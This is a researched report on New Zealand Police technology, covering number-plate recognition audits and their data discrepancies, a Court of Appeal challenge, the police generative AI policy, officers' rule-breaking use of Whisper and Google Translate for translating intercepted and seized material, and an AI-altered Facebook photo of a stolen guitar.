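Police did not volunteer some of the most informative documents. RNZ used the OIA to obtain a March 2025 memo from what it called the police's "technology watchdog", possibly the Technology Assurance team. In the memo, the watchdog warned that if Customs joined Auror, it might see information that police had entered for retailers. That December, RNZ (2025) reported that police were cutting back what they shared on the platform.

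### The ANPR audits

Police have published ANPR audits for 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026. A data scientist led the Assurance Group's 2024 audit, and the published report does not mention Chen or his team.

In the first audit, in October 2022, Police compared more than 350,000 transactions spanning three and a half years with other police data. They found signs of possible misuse by roughly six of the 6,150 people with access. When they published the results, they promised regular audits and said they were working with both companies on stronger controls (New Zealand Police, 2023).

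The second audit, New Zealand Police's *Follow-up audit of Police staff use of Automatic Number Plate Recognition (ANPR)* (2024), used similar methods and sample checks. By then ANPR had more than 8,600 registered users. The auditors counted ordinary searches of past sightings separately from "tracking" requests, which alert an officer each time a camera detects the vehicle.

| Year to June | Auror searches | SaferCities searches | Auror tracking | SaferCities tracking |
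|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 17,240 | not given | 312 | not given |
| 2021 | 63,874 | not given | 1,338 | not given |
| 2022 | 114,025 | not given | 2,056 | not given |
| 2023 | 195,747 | 249,610 | 1,206 | 243 |
| 2024 | 247,162 | 441,460 | 406 | 145 |

Tracking fell after Police issued new instructions on when staff could use it. In their summary, the auditors put it at 20 to 30 requests a month in the last year, but the figures in their tables come to about 46 a month.

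The discrepancy in the search figures is larger. The two platforms' totals for the year to June 2024 add up to about 689,000, whereas RNZ's *Police not looking into misuse of vehicle-spotting cameras* (2025) reported just over 500,000. Newer police figures support the lower number. RNZ's *Police use of number plate spotting technology continues to rise* (2025) reported that SaferCities searches rose 26 percent to 342,000 in the following year, which implies about 271,000 the year before, far below the audit's 441,460.

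The problem probably comes from the SaferCities data. The audit's annual figure for the year to June 2023 is 249,610, but its monthly figures for that year total about 151,000. The monthly count doubled between June and July 2023 and nearly halved between March and April 2024. A change in how the system recorded searches would explain these jumps better than a change in police work. The growth is real, since Auror's figures rose fourteenfold in four years without such jumps.

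The newer figures, from a police report that was probably the 2025 audit, showed a total of almost 600,000 searches a year. According to the report, much of the growth came from SaferCities' expansion into parts of the country where it previously had few cameras.

### Possible misuse

The rules for live tracking are stricter than those for ordinary searches, but an officer could avoid them by repeatedly searching for the same plate. In November 2024, Mike Webb, by then the police's chief assurance officer, warned an internal committee that staff might be doing this, citing "significant" repeat searching. He also said some people were still using the platforms "without legitimate use cases". RNZ reported that staff cut back on repeat searches after being told to stop.

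Police refused to release the draft report that the committee had considered, on the grounds that it was a draft and contained sensitive operational information. The published audit gives figures for repeat searches and refers to "pseudo-tracking", so RNZ's report that the final version did not mention the problem is not quite right. However, the audit omits Webb's warning and presents the figures as reassuring because the share of repeat searches had not increased, although the number had. On SaferCities, the average number of vehicles that police searched for more than once in a month rose from 4,907 to 7,463.

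Police told RNZ that they had not been looking into deliberate misuse. They argued that a count of repeat searches does not prove misuse, that they had no threshold for how many were too many, and that Webb's second remark was about risks in general. They saw the issue mainly as one of how the systems capture data. They are right that a count does not prove misuse, as several officers may need to search for the same plate in the same case. But that is a reason to investigate a sample of these searches, and the October 2025 report still said that "further investigation is required".

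The 2024 auditors were also reassured by the jobs of the heaviest users, who included intelligence and surveillance staff. Their jobs make widespread searching out of idle curiosity less likely, but cannot show that any one search was justified. In the OIA request *ANPR Audit results*, M B asked Police whether "audit" included checking that each live alert had lawful authority. The 2024 report mentions checks to validate the use of alerts, but does not give the number of alerts that had a warrant or came under an exception.

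### The Court of Appeal case

An audit can find that staff followed police rules even if the rules are unlawful. In 2024, two District Court judges held that using ANPR was not a police search. Three defendants, facing charges that included burglary and driving while disqualified, took the issue to the Court of Appeal, which heard them in September 2025. The main question was whether Police needed a warrant or production order, or could rely on an exception to the Privacy Act's rule on disclosing personal information. The defendants' lawyers argued that Police were avoiding the warrants and production orders that control other searches. The Crown replied that retailers chose to install the cameras and share the information, and that Police did nothing unfair or unlawful by using it.

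The judges also did not know how many cameras Auror used, because the company had refused to tell the courts, citing commercial sensitivity. "We don't know how pervasive this system is," Justice Cooke said, according to RNZ. Police could publish every search their staff make without showing how pervasive the system is.

The court reserved its decision, and the case was still pending in December 2025. An undated Otago Daily Times report, *Court dismisses appeal over police using number plate technology*, is probably about the same case. If so, the challenge to the evidence has failed in that court.

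### Number plate recognition on officers' phones

Police are extending ANPR to the phones that officers carry. They completed a technical test in January 2026 and have since approved an operational pilot. As of September 2026, only four police vehicles had in-car ANPR. Police will use the phones mainly to find stolen vehicles and vehicles or people "of interest", a category that covers any information relevant to how police deal with them. The phones will also notify officers if a vehicle's registration or safety certificate expired more than two months ago.

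New Zealand Police have published the Privacy Impact Assessment, an account of the expert panel's advice and the paper seeking approval for the pilot. This is close to what Chen and Allen asked for in 2020, when outsiders could not see which trials the approving groups were considering. The software does not archive notifications that officers ignore, and each new notification overwrites the last. This is good for the privacy of drivers police do not stop, but it will prevent auditors from comparing them with those they do.

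## Generative AI: the rules and the Whisper translation test

For nearly two years, Police banned staff from using generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or other content in response to a request. Chen dated the "blanket ban" to May 2023 in the slides for his March 2025 university talk. The ban did not apply to older kinds of AI, which Police used to sort online crime reports, control drones, sort drug samples, and score risk in youth offending and domestic violence cases.

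### From the ban to a policy

The ban was part of the general rules on computer use. New Zealand Police's *Information security* (2024) forbids staff to enter police information, or personal information that Police hold, into any website or service, specifically including AI services, that Police have not formally approved. This is narrower than a "blanket ban", because staff could use a service once Police had approved it. A member of the Police Executive or a director could also give written permission for an otherwise forbidden use. If the use might harm police systems, the Chief Information Officer had to agree as well.

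In May 2024, Police said they had no work under way to change the rule, according to RNZ's *Police not looking to alter their ban on use of generative AI* (2024). Axon, the American company that supplies their tasers, had begun offering US police departments Draft One, which writes reports for patrol officers. New Zealand Police knew of no formal approach about it. A spokesperson said any change would first require "rigorous assurances" about a product's effectiveness, security, fairness and accountability.

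Early that year, the Evidence Based Policing Centre at New Zealand Police had completed two reviews of the opportunities and challenges of AI for law enforcement in New Zealand, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The reviews used only openly available information, and New Zealand Police stress that they do not use the technologies described unless the reviews specifically say so.

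Police approved the Acceptable Use of Generative AI policy on 10 March 2025 and published it at noon on the day of Chen's talk. Chen described several pressures on Police. Some staff had seen what forces overseas were achieving and wanted the same tools, while others doubted the tools' abilities or feared automation. Ministers wanted public services to use more technology, but there was public concern about how Police used it. Money was short, and police errors could have serious consequences for the public. Chen presented the policy as a way to let people use the tools where it was safe, instead of allowing or blocking them for everyone.

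Chen listed possible uses, including searching documents with ordinary questions, summarising very large amounts of material, and spotting anomalies in text, audio and video. Near the end of the talk, he asked "Should we do it?", which he contrasted with "Can we do it?". Besides public trust, he gave two reasons for caution: police data was not good enough for some of the most valuable applications, and natural justice (the right to a fair process) "demands human accountability".

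### What the policy requires

Police evaluate each tool separately and approve it for a limited scope. They can restrict it to certain tasks, work groups or risk levels, require extra authorisation, or combine these limits. Approval to summarise internal documents, for example, would not by itself let a detective use the same tool on witness statements.

Chen called the risk levels "EU AI Act-esque", after the European Union law that imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI and bans a few. He said that in the EU any law enforcement use counts as high risk or above. That slightly overstates the Act, which lists particular law enforcement uses as high risk, such as assessing the reliability of evidence. But Police had good reason to adapt the levels, because a scale that put most of their work at the top would not help them tell risky uses from routine ones.

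Every user must complete online training before getting access, and remains accountable for how they use the output. Staff must label AI-generated content, and misuse may breach the code of conduct, according to The AI Corner, a New Zealand newsletter. Each tool needs a business owner at the rank of Superintendent or higher, who must make sure someone regularly monitors how well it works. The policy provides for audits of use every six months and itself has a six-month review period.

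Staff may not use generative AI in a fully automated way or use its output in any court context. The wording in Chen's slides is "not currently permitted" for both, which leaves room for change. In August 2025, Police organised mock hearings in three High Courts to test whether AI-derived evidence would be admissible, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *New Zealand* (2026), part of an Oxford survey of AI in justice systems. A real judge and real lawyers took part, and they explored problems including algorithms whose reasoning nobody can inspect and search warrants based on AI analysis.

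The policy also covers generative AI that vendors use, which Chen described as "closing off loopholes". Staff already need approval to turn on a function that a supplier has added. A separate authority covers urgent use, with a high threshold. Police kept free online generative AI tools blocked because they considered the risk of leaking data unacceptable, and Chen expected Police to monitor prompts in real time in future. Blocking and monitoring work on police devices, but they cannot stop an officer from using these tools on a personal laptop at home.

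### Copilot Chat and other approved tools

When Chen gave the talk, Police had not approved any generative AI tool for general or operational use. The one trial he listed had 250 participants and tested Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a general-purpose chatbot, mostly for office work. Chen described the tool as cheap, very easy to use and technically very limited. For instance, it could not take a file larger than one megabyte.

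Copilot Chat was an awkward first test for the new approach because the policy depends on limiting a technology by use case and identifying its business owner. Chen said Copilot Chat was "very hard to limit by use case" and that its many uses made it hard to identify an owner. Police therefore have to rely more on training and audits for a chatbot than for a tool that does only one job.

Police staff were actively using Copilot Chat by June 2026. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, they can use it to find public information, draft and summarise documents, do preliminary data analysis and prepare training material. It works with information from the web and documents that users supply, and has no direct access to data on police devices or the main police system. Microsoft does not train its models on what police staff enter. Police were still trialling a second Microsoft-based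 tool, the Azure OpenAI Information Assistant, which answers questions about internal police instructions and has no access to information about people.

These are cautious choices, and mostly concern paperwork. Investigators had already used AI on much more sensitive material.

### The murder investigation

In July 2024, Shulai Wang's body was found in a bag at Gulf Harbour, north of Auckland. Police named their investigation into the suspected cult killing Operation Parade. *Police AI* (Pennington, 2026), written for RNZ, describes what followed, using hundreds of pages of emails and reports that Police released under the OIA.

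Officers had 250 hours of Mandarin audio from intercepted phone calls, in more than 2,500 files. Interpreters were available, but not for enough hours, and officers believed that several targets had become much more likely to flee. They turned to Whisper, a model OpenAI released in 2022 that transcribes speech and can translate it into English.

Whisper processed the audio in 10 hours. Police estimated that a person would have needed about 750 hours, or three hours for each hour of recording, at a cost of $50,000. These figures overstate the saving somewhat, because qualified translators still had to check anything that Police wanted to use as evidence. Whisper was useful because it showed investigators which conversations, or parts of them, to send to the translators first. This was a considerable advantage because the suspects might leave the country.

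Other teams began using automated translation too. Police transcribers heard about it and feared for their jobs. Police then set up a formal six-month test with controls.

### How a test could run during the ban

All this happened while the ban was in force, and within months of Police telling RNZ that they had no plans to change it. There are two likely explanations. Police may have formally approved Whisper, in which case using it did not break the computer rules. The July 2024 trial-or-adoption policy covered generative AI, so a unit could propose such a tool like any other. Alternatively, a member of the executive or a director may have approved an exception in writing.

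Pennington (2026), in *Police say they're assessing how to use emerging technology*, described Whisper as a system that Police had vetted for use, which fits either explanation. He does not say in either of his October 2026 reports who approved the first use in Operation Parade, or whether the approval came before officers ran the audio through the software.

Chen's slides are inconclusive. He did not mention Whisper in March 2025, when the test was ending or had just ended, and he listed Copilot Chat as the only current trial. But he listed "broader use of transcription and translation" first among future uses, and "broader" suggests that Police were already doing some. Pennington's October reports do not mention Chen and describe the Technology Assurance team only as overseeing the rules.

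### The limits that officers broke

The test's rules barred officers from transcribing English with Whisper or using it on Māori or Pacific languages. But the evaluation at the end of the test found many cases of English transcription, and frontline investigators had also translated conversations in te reo Māori. In Waikato, investigators transcribed English and used AI to generate a document for disclosure in legal proceedings, although the police papers repeatedly warn against using AI for evidence.

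Some of these breaches were more dangerous than others. An English-speaking investigator can check an English transcript against the recording and correct it, but few could do this for Mandarin, even though the rules allowed Mandarin. The ban on English therefore makes limited sense as a protection against error. Pennington does not give a reason for it, but police may have introduced it partly because transcribers feared for their jobs.

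The ban on Māori and Pacific languages is easier to understand. One of the AI systems was "45 percent inaccurate" on these languages but officers used it anyway, according to an undated online summary of Pennington's *New Zealand Police restart AI trial after officers misused unapproved models*. The summary does not explain what the percentage measures or name the system, which may not be Whisper. If the figure is the share of words the software got wrong, an investigator could easily misunderstand a conversation. Māori and Pacific speakers would bear the consequences, and Police are supposed to consider this kind of unfairness before they approve a tool.

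Police went ahead with the rules despite an early warning that they lacked the resources to monitor them. The High Tech Crime Group, the unit behind the Clearview AI trial, had told them that "ongoing compliance is beyond current resourcing", Pennington reported.

Detective Inspector Stuart Mills, who managed intercept and technology operations, evaluated the test. He considered the breaches a serious risk to security and privacy and, given the pressure on investigators, "unfortunate but not unexpected". In March 2025, he argued that officers should keep Whisper because automated transcription and translation had become "essential". He also opposed further restrictions, which he said "would likely hinder its effectiveness", according to Pennington. He warned that without a permanent, approved tool, investigators would turn to unsecured translation sites.

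Police nevertheless stopped using Whisper that month, except for a few one-off cases that each needed three approvals. Several of these involved transcribing English from hundreds of prison phone calls, the same kind of work that officers had been forbidden to do during the test.

### The Google Translate breach

Investigators kept using AI. In one case, they used Cellebrite, a tool for extracting data from phones, to copy conversations from WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. One investigator then put 350,000 lines of these conversations into Google Translate. Pennington called the material audio, but Google Translate mainly takes text, so the lines were probably messages or transcripts.

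The investigators explained in an email that they needed to grade the material quickly and decide what to pass to the translators. Otherwise, they wrote, the investigation could run "for years damaging the police's reputation". Pennington thought it was probably a financial investigation in 2025.

Their need was much the same as in Operation Parade, but the method was much riskier. Google Translate was not approved for police evidence, and the computer rules had explicitly prohibited such uploads since at least May 2024. WeChat conversations could also include private messages from people who were not suspected of anything. Other investigators took evidence home and processed it on personal devices, and a police report warned that the workarounds risked "exposing confidential information". Pennington's reports do not mention any leak.

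### Slow rules or rule-breaking?

Investigators and their managers largely blamed the approval process. In July 2025, a detective constable in the Western Bay of Plenty wrote, "Man what a process trying to get this approved!" A manager in the High Tech Crime Group complained about "constant change" in the rules that the Technology Assurance team oversaw, and added, "We are exhausted." Mills told colleagues that the lack of a secure, approved tool had "driven staff toward these risky workarounds", and that Police urgently needed their own.

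Kathryn Dalziel, a barrister and privacy law expert, disagreed. She told RNZ's *Checkpoint* programme that it was "absolutely unacceptable" for police to take data home and load it into outside systems, Pennington reported. Detectives often work under pressure but are still expected to follow the rules on search and evidence.

Mills has the better explanation for the use of Google Translate. He predicted in March that investigators would turn to unsecured services, and the emails show a team with an urgent job and no quick, approved way to do it. His explanation depends on the upload having happened after Police withdrew Whisper. Pennington gives no exact date, but the order of his account implies that it did.

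But the lack of an approved tool cannot explain the breaches during the test, when officers had Whisper and used it for forbidden purposes. Giving them a secure translator removes the main reason to use Google Translate, but it does not stop them from using the translator on te reo Māori or in a court document. To prevent that, someone has to check how they use it, and Mills's objection to more controls is least convincing here. Police could reasonably have dropped the ban on English and closely monitored compliance with the other limits. They would have had to pay for the monitoring, and the High Tech Crime Group had already warned that it lacked the resources.

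### Whisper inside Cellebrite

Police began to bring Whisper back in October 2025, about seven months after withdrawing it. According to Pennington, the workarounds pushed them into the decision. This time, the translator was becoming part of Cellebrite, which investigators already used, so they could translate material in the same system that held it instead of moving it to an outside website.

The SPRG had discussed the new function in July. The group wrote that there were no standard operating procedures, "audit controls, or training materials governing its use", and that staff needed to understand its limits as evidence. Under the generative AI policy, then four months old, users must be trained before they get access, and Police must audit use every six months. Whisper would have met neither requirement if deployed in the state the group described.

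The note may show the approval process working as intended, since the SPRG is supposed to find such gaps before staff start using a tool. That would be reassuring if Police had filled the gaps by October. They seem to have done something, since the summary of Pennington's report on the restarted trial describes nine months of use by the High Tech Crime Group with "additional controls", but the summary does not list those controls. In October 2026, Pennington found that Whisper appeared to be widely available and that it was still unclear how Police audited its use.

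The same problem had come up in 2024, when Police started using Whisper without detailed audit controls, although they agreed to record more in the logs. They then ran a six-month test in which officers repeatedly broke the rules, so the need for better checks should have been obvious by July 2025.

On whether the public would see any reviews, the SPRG's report said, "No assessments or reviews are being considered for these new functionalities." This may mean only that there was nothing to publish, but it may also mean that Police did not plan to assess the functions at all. That would be hard to justify for software that translates private conversations.

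The public had little chance of finding out about the tool. Police have promised to disclose approved generative AI tools "where appropriate" on the Technology Capabilities List, and wrote internally that they were keeping the public informed "to the greatest extent possible". But the edition of the list from the month Whisper returned does not mention translation. The Blavatnik School of Government's June 2026 survey of New Zealand lists 25 tools, including Cellebrite and Copilot Chat, but not Whisper.

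Police declined RNZ's request for an interview. In a statement on 19 October 2026, Mills said Police had to balance finding critical information quickly against privacy and security. He said they had "developed approved solutions", which he did not name, and had robust testing, assurance and approval processes.

### The altered photograph

A month before the Whisper reports, Auckland police had a smaller and more public failure with generative AI. On 16 September 2026, they posted a photograph on Facebook of an officer and three music store workers with a stolen bass guitar they had recovered after more than three years. The post described it as a Fender worth $4,299. The guitar in the picture had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and commenters quickly pointed out that a Squier was worth far less.

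A police staff member used AI to improve a photograph of a stolen Fender bass guitar, and the software added the wrong logo, according to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), which drew on RNZ's reporting. The store's manager said he was told the bass had looked "too blurry" in the original. Police admitted using AI, which News Wire reported was against their policy, and deleted the post after RNZ sent them questions.
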